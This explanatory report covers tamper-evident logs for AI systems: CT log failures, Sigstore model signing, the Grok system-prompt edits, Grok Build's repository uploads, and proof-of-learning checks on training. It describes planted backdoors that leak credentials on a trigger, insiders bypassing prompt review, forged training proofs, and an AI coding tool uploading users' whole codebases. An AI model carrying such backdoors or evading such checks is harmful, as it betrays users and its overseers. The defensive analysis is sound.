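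Chrome instead uses SCT auditing. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates and receipts they encounter, and Google checks that the certificates are in the logs. If Chrome audits each certificate with probability $p$ and an attacker uses fraudulent certificates $n$ times against these users, the chance of detecting at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a hypothetical sampling rate of 1%, the chance of detection is 63% after 100 uses but less than 10% after 10. SCT auditing therefore protects users well against mass interception but only weakly against an attack on a single target. It also gives Google part of the browsing history of everyone who opts in.

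Newer transparency logs rely on witnesses. A witness stores the last head it signed for each log. It countersigns a new head only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains. The specification *tlog cosignature* has clients check for a quorum of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. Gossip usually uncovers a split view after the victim has accepted the certificate, whereas a client that requires witness signatures can reject the certificate at the start.

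The size of the quorum determines whether honest witnesses can prevent a split view. If a client requires signatures from three out of five witnesses, two conflicting heads need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness won't do. If the client requires only two out of five, the operator can show one tree to two witnesses and a different tree to another two, and the split view succeeds even though every witness followed the rules.

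Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who designs such logs, lists stronger protection against split views among the main differences between the newer logs and CT. Clients of the newer logs also check inclusion proofs instead of promises of inclusion. Sigstore's log of software signatures and Apple's log of its AI server software belong to the same family. The witness network is still young, and Transparency.dev lists Google's staging witnesses as running but its production witness as in preparation. *Fortress* (2026) proposes doing without outside parties by passing log heads along users' existing connections, such as contact lists in a messaging app.

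### What the mathematics guarantees

Dowling and colleagues gave CT a formal analysis and proved four properties:

- A log operator can't produce two different lists of entries that match the same head.
- An operator can't produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry that isn't in the list.
- An operator can't produce a valid consistency proof between two heads unless the older list is the beginning of the newer one.
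- A dishonest monitor can't frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry that the operator did include.

The first three assume only that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The proofs show how to convert any successful attack on the log into such a pair. The fourth also assumes that nobody can forge the operator's signature.

These properties don't stop an operator from signing different heads for two audiences. They guarantee that the heads can't be reconciled once somebody compares them, and that comparison depends on gossip or witnesses. Dowling and colleagues also leave out threats in which somebody fails to act, such as a monitor that finds a fraudulent certificate and doesn't tell the site's owner. They regard such failures as a matter for contracts, not cryptography.

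Treitz's later analysis includes that possibility. It used an automated proof tool called Tamarin to check whether investigators can always identify who was responsible for a fraudulent certificate. In basic CT, they can if both the logs and the monitor are honest. SCT auditing removes the need to trust the logs for audited certificates, but the monitor can still fail to act on what it finds. Treitz sketches a remedy in which monitors sign receipts for what they have seen, though nobody has deployed it. In most browsers, users still depend on the log operators. Each browser trusts seven or eight of them and requires receipts from two, so two colluding operators could be enough to hide a certificate.

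### How logs have failed

Accidents have caused far more trouble than dishonest operators. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which put the log permanently out of use. Only one of the 23 had a security breach as its root cause. Most often, operators issued receipts for certificates but never added the certificates to the tree. In other cases, configuration mistakes produced conflicting heads. One operator reused a log's signing key for a test log, and another connected a test log to the production system. To outside observers, conflicting heads produced by accident look the same as a deliberate split view.

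A single wrong bit ended DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that didn't match the signed head. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the error to one entry whose correct hash wasn't in the tree. After DigiCert reported that a bit had shifted, Ayer found which one by flipping each bit of that hash in turn until the result matched a value in the tree. DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because it would have had to find a certificate that produced the faulty hash, which is infeasible, or sign a second head for the same number of entries, which is what a dishonest operator would do. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced the log's retirement and suggested a hardware fault or a cosmic ray as the likely cause.

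Existing certificates kept working because each one also had a receipt from another log. An AI company with only one log of its model updates wouldn't have that protection. A tamper-evident log can show that something changed, but not whether an attacker or a faulty memory chip caused it, and a strict design makes the change equally hard to undo in either case.

DigiCert lost another log, Nessie 2025, in March 2025, when its database couldn't keep up and entries went missing from the tree. The company's review, posted to a public mailing list in *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), found that automatic alerts fired during the incident but nobody acted until 31 March. One alert for slow disks went off only at 70%, although anything above 10% indicated a problem. The team responsible for responding didn't know the log's code. DigiCert blamed "alert fatigue", gaps in training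 and unclear ownership. In July, Chrome retired a third DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, after errors that *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) called unrecoverable.

### The move to tiles

Many of these failures came from running logs on large databases. According to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), Let's Encrypt, the non-profit CA that issues most of the web's certificates, was paying almost a million dollars a year in cloud costs for its logs. Each log covered six months of certificates and took up 7 to 10 terabytes. One test log failed when it reached the database's 16-terabyte limit.

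The replacement stores the tree as tiles, which are ordinary files with 256 hashes or certificates each. A client downloads the tiles it needs and assembles the proof itself, whereas in the old design a server computes a separate proof for each request. A tile of hashes covers eight levels of the tree, so a proof in a log with 80 million entries takes about four tiles of 8 KB each. That is much more data than the 27 hashes a server would send in the old design, but the files are the same for everyone, so cheap storage and caches can serve them.

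Tile-based logs also eliminate the 24-hour promise. The operator adds the certificate to the tree before issuing the receipt, which adds a short wait. Beshane measured the same trade-off in recording AI requests. Ayer estimates that this change, together with simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

*Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt ran three tile-based logs for a year, with one server handling each log's new entries. Valsorda estimated that a similar log would cost about $10,000 a year. Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its old logs in December 2025 and now runs only tile-based ones. The new software has had problems, and IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists one log that the company retired because of a bug.

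MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* opposes the change and announces that the monitoring service won't read the new logs. It calls the format a step backward and disputes the cost argument, estimating that a suitable database should cost no more than $200,000 a year. Whoever is right about the cost, McPherrin's warning to monitors applies. A monitor that can't read tiles has only a partial view, and its customers may not realise that it has stopped seeing some of their certificates.

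### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina later said the certificates were for internal tests and that somebody had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives a full timeline.

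Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. It revoked four others within minutes and another four after 19 to 42 days. The remaining three were still valid in September 2025, and the oldest dated from 24 May. All twelve were in public logs. CAs normally submit a certificate to the logs before issuing it, so the first was probably visible for more than 18 months before anyone raised the alarm.

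Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice. It operates CT logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to unexpected certificates. It identified three reasons why it missed these:

- Its alerting system didn't work for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- Its filters weren't good enough, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all of its own domains.

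The first problem is a bug, but the other two are about volume. A company that logs every read of its model weights could easily end up in the same situation, with staff turning off alerts because almost all of them concern routine work.

Cloudflare at first missed even direct reports of the certificates. Somebody posted about them on Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare received a report through its vulnerability programme early on 2 September and another the next day, but staff mistriaged both. Youfu Zhang (2025) then described three of the certificates in *Incident Report*, a message to a public mailing list. Cloudflare's team replied 34 minutes later and declared an incident about half an hour after that. Fina had revoked all the certificates by the following morning.

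Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. An attacker would have needed the private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina, but Chrome's, Mozilla's and Apple's didn't. Cloudflare considers the discovery lucky. Most programs that connect securely to 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them. Browser companies have been closing this kind of gap. DigiCert announced that it would log every public certificate from June 2026, including test certificates, to comply with Chrome's rules for CAs.

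The trees and signatures worked as designed. Fina's entries were in the logs, unaltered and open to anyone, for as long as the certificates existed. But someone has to look for a bad entry to find it, and the people with the most reason to look had no working search. After Zhang's message prompted others to examine Fina's record, they took only a day to find a suspicious certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and several more for addresses on private networks.

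## Signed model releases in Sigstore, and the Grok prompt change

Sigstore is a set of free services for signing software. It keeps a public log of signatures, much as Certificate Transparency does for website certificates, and since 2025 publishers have been able to use it for AI models. Google's reason for signing models is that someone could tamper with them as they pass between companies. Often one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application. They share the files through model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle that store models for download. Anyone who breaks in along the way can alter the weights, and people can't detect the change by inspecting the weights themselves because there are billions of them.

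Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built a tool for signing models through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the tool's file format, which works with ordinary keys and certificates as well as with Sigstore.

### One release, step by step

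Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the tool on Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. The publisher types one command, which starts this sequence:

1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration file and the tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbers for the model).
2. It lists each file's name and hash in a manifest.
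3. It creates a new pair of keys in memory and asks the publisher to log in to an account, for example at GitHub or Google.
4. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
5. The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which never reaches the disk.
6. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and certificate with a timestamp and returns an inclusion proof.
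7. The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and log details in a small file, `model.sig`, which the publisher uploads next to the model.

If an automated training pipeline signs the model, the certificate can carry the pipeline's identity instead of a person's, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains.

Because the certificate is short-lived, the publisher has no long-term key to guard. Even if a user downloads the model a year later, after the certificate has expired, Rekor's timestamp shows that the publisher signed while it was still valid. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Rekor's operator could fake a timestamp over a short period, but not easily over a long one.

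To verify the model, the user gives the tool the folder, the signature file, and the account that should have signed. The tool checks the certificate, the log entry, and the signature on the manifest, then hashes all the files again. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, specifies that the signature is valid only if every file matches. It recommends checking right after the download and again just before loading the model, because somebody could alter the files on the user's disk in between.

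### When one byte differs

If one byte in a weights file changes, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails even if every other file passes. When Red Hat deleted Granite's configuration file as a test, the tool reported "Signature mismatch". A faulty download would produce the same failure as an attack.

An attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different account, which produces a genuine certificate, log entry and signature, all in the attacker's name. This attack fails only if the user requires a particular identity, so the user has to know in advance which account the real publisher uses. The simplest attack is to remove the signature file, which works on anyone who accepts unsigned models.

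The tool signs the whole list because signing each file separately would let someone combine files from different releases. Red Hat points out that every file would then pass its own check, though the publisher never intended them to work together. The list also makes large models easier to handle, because the tool can hash several files at once and split very large ones into pieces. A user who needs only one of the formats on a hub can check only the files in that format.

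Google's claim that the public log rules out split views, "so any user would get the exact same model", is too strong. As with certificates, somebody still has to compare log heads to detect a split view. Even with an honest log, a publisher can sign two versions of a model and send them to different customers, and both will verify. The log will contain an entry for each version, so customers who check it can find out.

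### Finding a release that nobody authorised

If an attacker takes over a publisher's account or release pipeline, a malicious model can pass every check above. But a Sigstore signature doesn't verify without a log entry, so the attacker has to leave a public record under the publisher's name. Sigstore's developers specifically had in mind a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had approved it. Only the publisher can tell that the release is unauthorised.

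A program called rekor-monitor checks that Rekor has only gained entries since the last check, then searches the new entries for a chosen identity. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, published in December 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the company's work to make the program ready for everyday use. According to the article, the program now supports the newest version of Rekor and can check certificates against a list of trusted authorities, which helps filter out irrelevant entries. Trail of Bits also finished a ready-made workflow that anyone with a GitHub repository can run.

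A publisher might make all its releases from one pipeline on weekday afternoons. If rekor-monitor finds an entry on Sunday morning with the publisher's identity and the name of the workflow that started the signing, the publisher can warn users and withdraw the model the same day. Without the monitor, someone would have to notice an odd release page or build record, which an intruder may be able to hide. Trail of Bits' examples are Python packages, but the method doesn't depend on what the signed files contain.

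This can fail in several ways. An alert comes after the signing, so some users may already have the model. If the monitor runs in the GitHub account that the attacker has taken over, the attacker can switch it off, so it makes sense to run it elsewhere. An insider who slips altered weights into a scheduled release produces the log entry that the publisher expects. Many publishers won't run a monitor at all. Sigstore leaves monitoring to them, and Trail of Bits still listed a hosted service with email-style subscriptions as a next step.

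### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But NVIDIA instructs customers to verify the models with its certificate, not with a Sigstore identity. According to Red Hat, signature files of this kind contain the certificates but no log entry. The signatures therefore protect customers against altered files, but if someone stole NVIDIA's signing key, releases forged with it would pass verification and rekor-monitor would find no public record of the signing.

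The catalogue's page for Meta's Llama 3.1 also has a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so the signature confirms that the files are the ones NVIDIA posted, but not that they match what Meta released. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing at both points.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's Kaggle hub signs each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and records the event in Sigstore's log. Authors don't have to do anything new. HiddenLayer describes both NGC and Kaggle as actively adopting the format, which seems to overstate Kaggle's adoption if its system was still an experiment.

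Hugging Face matters more because of its size, but in April 2025 Red Hat described integration with it only as a possibility. There doesn't seem to be a public count of signed models. The share is probably very small, because few model authors supply even much simpler information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named the model they were based on and 7.1% named a training dataset. Adding either takes one line of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* mentions NVIDIA's expected $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face. NVIDIA already signs its own models, so signing could become more common there if the purchase is completed.

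### A valid signature on a bad model

A valid signature shows where a model came from, but not that it is safe. The most difficult case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the altered model in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to hand over a project's credentials. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes this experiment and another, BadEngram. In BadEngram, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters to hide a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use.

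Whether signing helps against a backdoor depends on who adds it and when. If a stranger alters a signed model and passes it off as the original, verification fails. If the stranger signs the altered model under another name and advertises it as an improved version, verification succeeds for anyone who trusts that name. If an employee of the developer poisons the training data, the company itself signs the backdoored weights, and the signature is valid. Google acknowledges this limit by making its guarantee conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure.

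CoSAI also accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Yet it claims in the same paper that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something fails. It's hard to see why, since a valid signature on a backdoored model is good evidence that the backdoor was there when the producer signed.

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models, which Microsoft announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). Help Net Security quotes the guidance's advice to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that a company should use signatures to confirm that it has the files the developer published before testing how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

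The order matters because a test result applies only to the files tested. If a company runs safety tests and a different file ends up on the server, the results are worthless, and without a hash nobody would know. Testing first also can't make up for missing provenance, since a backdoored model may behave normally until it meets its trigger. Neither provenance checks nor tests reliably find a backdoor in a model that the developer signed. The guidance therefore also recommends controls around the model, such as input and output filters, access limits, and human oversight. Companies can update these controls faster than they can retrain a model, but they can also weaken them just as fast without changing the signature on the weights.

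### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, a week after xAI released the Grok 3 model, users found a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without asking anyone, and said Musk wasn't involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the edit once users pointed it out.

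Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working, because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read. He was partly right, since users caught an edit that the company's own controls had let through. But they caught it only after it was live. The edit was also a plain sentence that mentioned two famous people, and a subtler one might have lasted much longer.

In May 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects. This time the answers were obvious enough for users to notice. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI attributed them to an unauthorised prompt change that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI didn't explain how an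 unauthorised person had got such access or why the change had at first gone unnoticed.

Both incidents changed Grok's answers without changing its weights, so a signature check on the weights would have passed even if xAI had run it every minute. A check on the prompt would have been far more useful. A simple program can hash the prompt that Grok is using, compare the result with the hash of the last version a reviewer approved, and raise an alert within minutes if the two differ. It can do this without interpreting the prompt.

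### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI made three promises, which events in July tested. It said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend, adding an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Outsiders could therefore read at least one relevant change before the worst posts appeared.

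xAI's own explanation pointed to something else. The company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok had brought back a set of old instructions. One of the lines it blamed told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched for that text and found that it had never been in the published history. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, also pointed out that xAI was updating the public copy by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically.

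GitHub keeps a repository's versions in a hash chain, so the public history is a tamper-evident log. But the instructions reached Grok by another route, so nobody needed to tamper with the log, which was incomplete from the start.

Users can also ask a chatbot for its prompt, but the answer is poor evidence. Willison first reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Later updates to his post suggested that the refusal might be a display bug, and that a prompt Heavy did print might be the ordinary Grok 4's, which Heavy had found through a web search.

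The company seems to have since stopped keeping its promise to publish Grok's prompts. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, showed that the repository of Grok prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025, although other repositories had been updated in September. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company released Grok 4.6, its new flagship model, in August. Unless Grok 4.6 runs on prompts that were nine months old at its release, the public copy is out of date.

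Outsiders can't directly check xAI's promise about reviews. The July change came in through code outside the prompt file, so a rule that covered only edits to that file might not have applied. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. xAI may well have had the monitoring team by then. If so, the team either missed posts that many other people saw or lacked the authority to stop them quickly.

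### What counts as a model update

The July failure shows that recording the prompt file isn't enough, because the text that matters is what the model receives after all the code has assembled it. A later case at the same company shows that even recording all the code would leave a gap.

In July 2026 a researcher known as Cereblab found that version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026) that one test repository held 12 gigabytes. The request to the model took about 192 kilobytes, while the upload reached 5.1 gigabytes. Turning off the "Improve the model" option didn't stop the uploads.

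A few hours after Cereblab published the findings, the uploads stopped, although users were still running version 0.2.93. xAI's server had begun sending the program two new settings, one of which was `disable_codebase_upload: true`. The program's hash stayed the same even though its handling of users' files had changed. Here the change was for the better, but xAI could have used the same switch to start uploads. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reports that xAI later published the tool's source code, with the upload feature disabled but still partly present. Publishing the code helps outsiders find such switches, but they would also need a record of the settings to know how the switches were set on a given day.

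A change record for a deployed AI system should therefore cover at least these parts:

| Part | Example of a change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and model files | someone fine-tunes the model or plants a backdoor | the signed manifest of file hashes |
| System prompt | an employee adds an instruction about Musk and Trump | the full text that reaches the model, or its hash, and who approved it |
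| Filters | an engineer loosens the filter on the model's output | each filter's version and settings |
| Tools | an agent gains permission to send email | the available tools, their versions and their permissions |
| Routing | the service sends some questions to a smaller model | which model answered each request |
| Remote settings | a server switches uploads on or off | each value, when it changed and who changed it |

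Routing is easy to overlook because it can change answers without changing any model. A company might have valid signatures for both a large and a small model and still be unable to tell which one gave a customer bad advice.

The signing format could be extended to all of this. Its manifest already covers several files, and CoSAI suggests using the same approach for datasets and agents. A company could sign one list of hashes for the whole deployment, log a new list whenever any part changes, and include the current list's hash in the log entry for each customer request. Because prompts that include the date or the customer's name vary between requests, the company would hash the template and log the inserted details separately. The bank from the earlier example could then look up the exact configuration that produced the mortgage recommendation.

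This still relies on the company to list what it is running. An employee who can bypass the release process can change the live prompt without updating the list, as someone apparently did at xAI in May 2025. A separate program that hashes the live configuration would let the company detect this. Customers who don't trust the company would need attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a statement of the software it has loaded.

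## Weight snapshots as evidence of how a model was trained

A valid signature identifies the weights a company released, but not how it trained them. To decide whether the company ever trained on a certain set of medical records, a court needs evidence from the training itself. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps, each using a small batch of data. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can resume training after a crash. If the company adds a hash of each checkpoint to a hash chain and deposits the log heads with an outsider, it has a tamper-evident record of how the weights changed.

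### What the hashes prove by themselves

If the log has 18 of these hashes and the company later hands over the checkpoints, an outsider can hash them and confirm that all 18 files existed, in that order, by the times in the log.

The hashes of consecutive checkpoints look unrelated whether or not training led from one to the other, so they can't be used to verify that it did. The company could have logged 17 files of random numbers followed by its finished model, and the log would still pass every integrity check.

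To check how training led from one checkpoint to the next, an inspector needs a training transcript, which records the data in the order the model saw it, the training settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. The inspector loads checkpoint 7, runs the training steps on the data listed in the transcript, and compares the result with checkpoint 8. If they match, the listed data and settings do lead from checkpoint 7 to checkpoint 8. Even with a transcript, the inspector needs the log, because otherwise the company could wait until the inspector picked a segment and then prepare a correct version of only that segment.

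### Logging on the chip

A company that keeps its own log can leave out an entire training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips should write the log instead. The aim was to let governments check whether companies, or other governments, follow rules on large training runs, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain data. The scheme has five steps:

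1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip and hashes the weights in its memory. Large models are spread over many chips, so each hash covers only part of the model.
2. The developer stores the weights behind each hash and keeps a transcript of every training run.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of all the developer's chips, checks them for physical tampering, and reads their hashes.
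4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them.
5. On an isolated cluster of machines that both sides trust, they recompute selected segments and check the transcript against the rules.

The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load different weights just before each snapshot.

Shavit calculates how many chips the inspector needs to check. Suppose a developer owns 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly trains a model the size of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. At full speed this takes about 6,667 chip-days, so a developer who spreads the work over a year needs about 18 chips. A randomly chosen chip has a 1.83% chance of being one of them. If chips log a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a chip has at least one from a 30-day period is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95%. Each inspection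 therefore has about a 1.74% chance of finding evidence, and the chance that $n$ inspections find some is

$$1-(1-0.0174)^n$$

This reaches 90% at 132 inspections a year, or 11 a month. For a developer with 100,000 chips, the inspector would need about 13,300 inspections a year, the same 13% of the stock. Bigger runs are easier to detect because they occupy more chips. Sixty inspections a year among 100,000 chips are enough for a run about 220 times the size of Chinchilla. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the developer, because the inspector then has more chances to pick each chip.

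These numbers apply to a run that reaches twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before the limit looks the same as one from a permitted run. They also assume that a single snapshot is enough to expose the run, which requires the inspector to tell a genuine transcript from a fake one. Shavit leaves that as an open problem. The firmware also can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and puts it one to five years away.

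### Why recomputed weights don't match exactly

Shavit's recomputation step comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a way for a company to prove that it had trained a model it claimed to own. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the data in each batch and hashes of that data. A verifier reruns the training between some of the saved snapshots, preferably where the weights changed most, and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

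The results are rarely identical because computers round numbers, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. Two runs of the same training procedure therefore soon differ in their last digits, which makes their hashes completely different. The inspector has to compare the weights themselves and allow some tolerance.

Jia and colleagues measured these differences on two image classifiers, each trained for 200 passes through 50,000 small images. They expressed the difference as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, it was 0.001 after a single recomputed step but about 0.96 after the whole run, even with the same starting weights and data order. An inspector who reran the whole training would therefore get a model almost as far from the original as an independently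 trained one. Short segments stay close enough to check, and saving a checkpoint once per pass, as many developers already do, kept the difference well below 1.

Ordinary software settings for repeatable results reduced the whole-run error to about 0.57 for the smaller classifier but did not produce a similar reduction for the larger one.

### Forged proofs and proof-of-training-data

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) undermined this claim by showing that forged proofs could pass the original checks. Jia and several of the original co-authors also co-wrote the second paper.

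Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, replied with new defences and a harder goal called proof-of-training-data. It is harder because proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who want to spend less than the original trainer. A company hiding its use of medical records knows the true transcript and may be willing to pay for extra computing to produce a false one.

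One defence ties the training run to the data. The developer computes a random seed

$$s = H(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,r)$$

where $d_1$ to $d_a$ are all the items in the dataset and $r$ is a short random number. This seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. If the company included the medical records in the dataset and later claims that it didn't, the dataset without them gives a different seed and a different order, which won't fit the checkpoints.

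The other defence relies on memorisation. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measured this by comparing the model's errors on training text with its errors on text it had never seen. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorisation of each segment of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data in every segment would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

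These tests exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs or contained made-up checkpoints, and segments in which the trainer had skipped some of the listed data. They can't detect undisclosed extra data, because the inspector doesn't know what to test for. When the experimenters added 5% computer code to one segment, the memorisation test missed it. But the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and recomputation confirmed the mismatch.

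The method would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it can't yet find copyright violations or small backdoors. The court might do better, because it has the medical records and could test whether any checkpoint had memorised them. The seed defence also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data. This is a serious gap, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

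*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead assumes that cheaters are rational and won't cheat unless it is profitable. This assumption seems reasonable for a cloud provider tempted to skip work, but less so for a government with a secret weapons programme.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights, instead of the weights themselves. They first measured how much honest runs differ across ten processors, then rejected anything outside that range. Their system blocked every attack they tried, including one designed to stay within the permitted range. Proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and a third older scheme each failed in at least one setting. Given how the original proof-of-learning fared, it would be wise to wait for other researchers to attack the new system.

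### Storage and secrecy

The hashes take up almost no space, but the checkpoints are large. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Saving it at each of 100,000 steps would require 20 petabytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes for the hashes. Saving it every 1,000 steps would reduce the total to 20 terabytes. Actual storage needs would be several times higher, because recomputation also requires the optimizer's state, the extra information that training carries from step to step.

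Spacing checkpoints further apart saves storage, but each check takes longer and may require a looser tolerance. Su and colleagues stored evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold while still blocking all their test attacks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's layers, recording values only at the boundaries between blocks of layers and recomputing the rest.

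Another option is to delete checkpoints during training. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a hash of each pass's checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the other checkpoints. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the total number of checks is fixed, a trainer who has seen all of them can fake the rest of the run without being caught.

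Keeping the training data secret is harder. Jia and colleagues suggest that a trainer with private data could publish only hashes and reveal the data for a segment when the verifier asks. But by their formula, checking 1% of each pass would reveal about 87% of the dataset over 200 passes, because every pass uses all the data in a new order. The problem is much smaller for language models, which are often trained on most of their data only once.

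The verifier also needs the weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer store rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different processor can reproduce them. The paper concedes that a company with secret weights could use only auditors it trusts with them. Shavit's isolated cluster would help, but someone has to build one that both sides trust and that can run the developer's training code.

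A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the disclosure altogether, because this kind of cryptographic proof lets a verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing the private data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it takes far more computation, involves randomness, and carries information from each step to the next. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports timings for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it got them by measuring individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results, without proving a complete training run.

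### How far the tests have got

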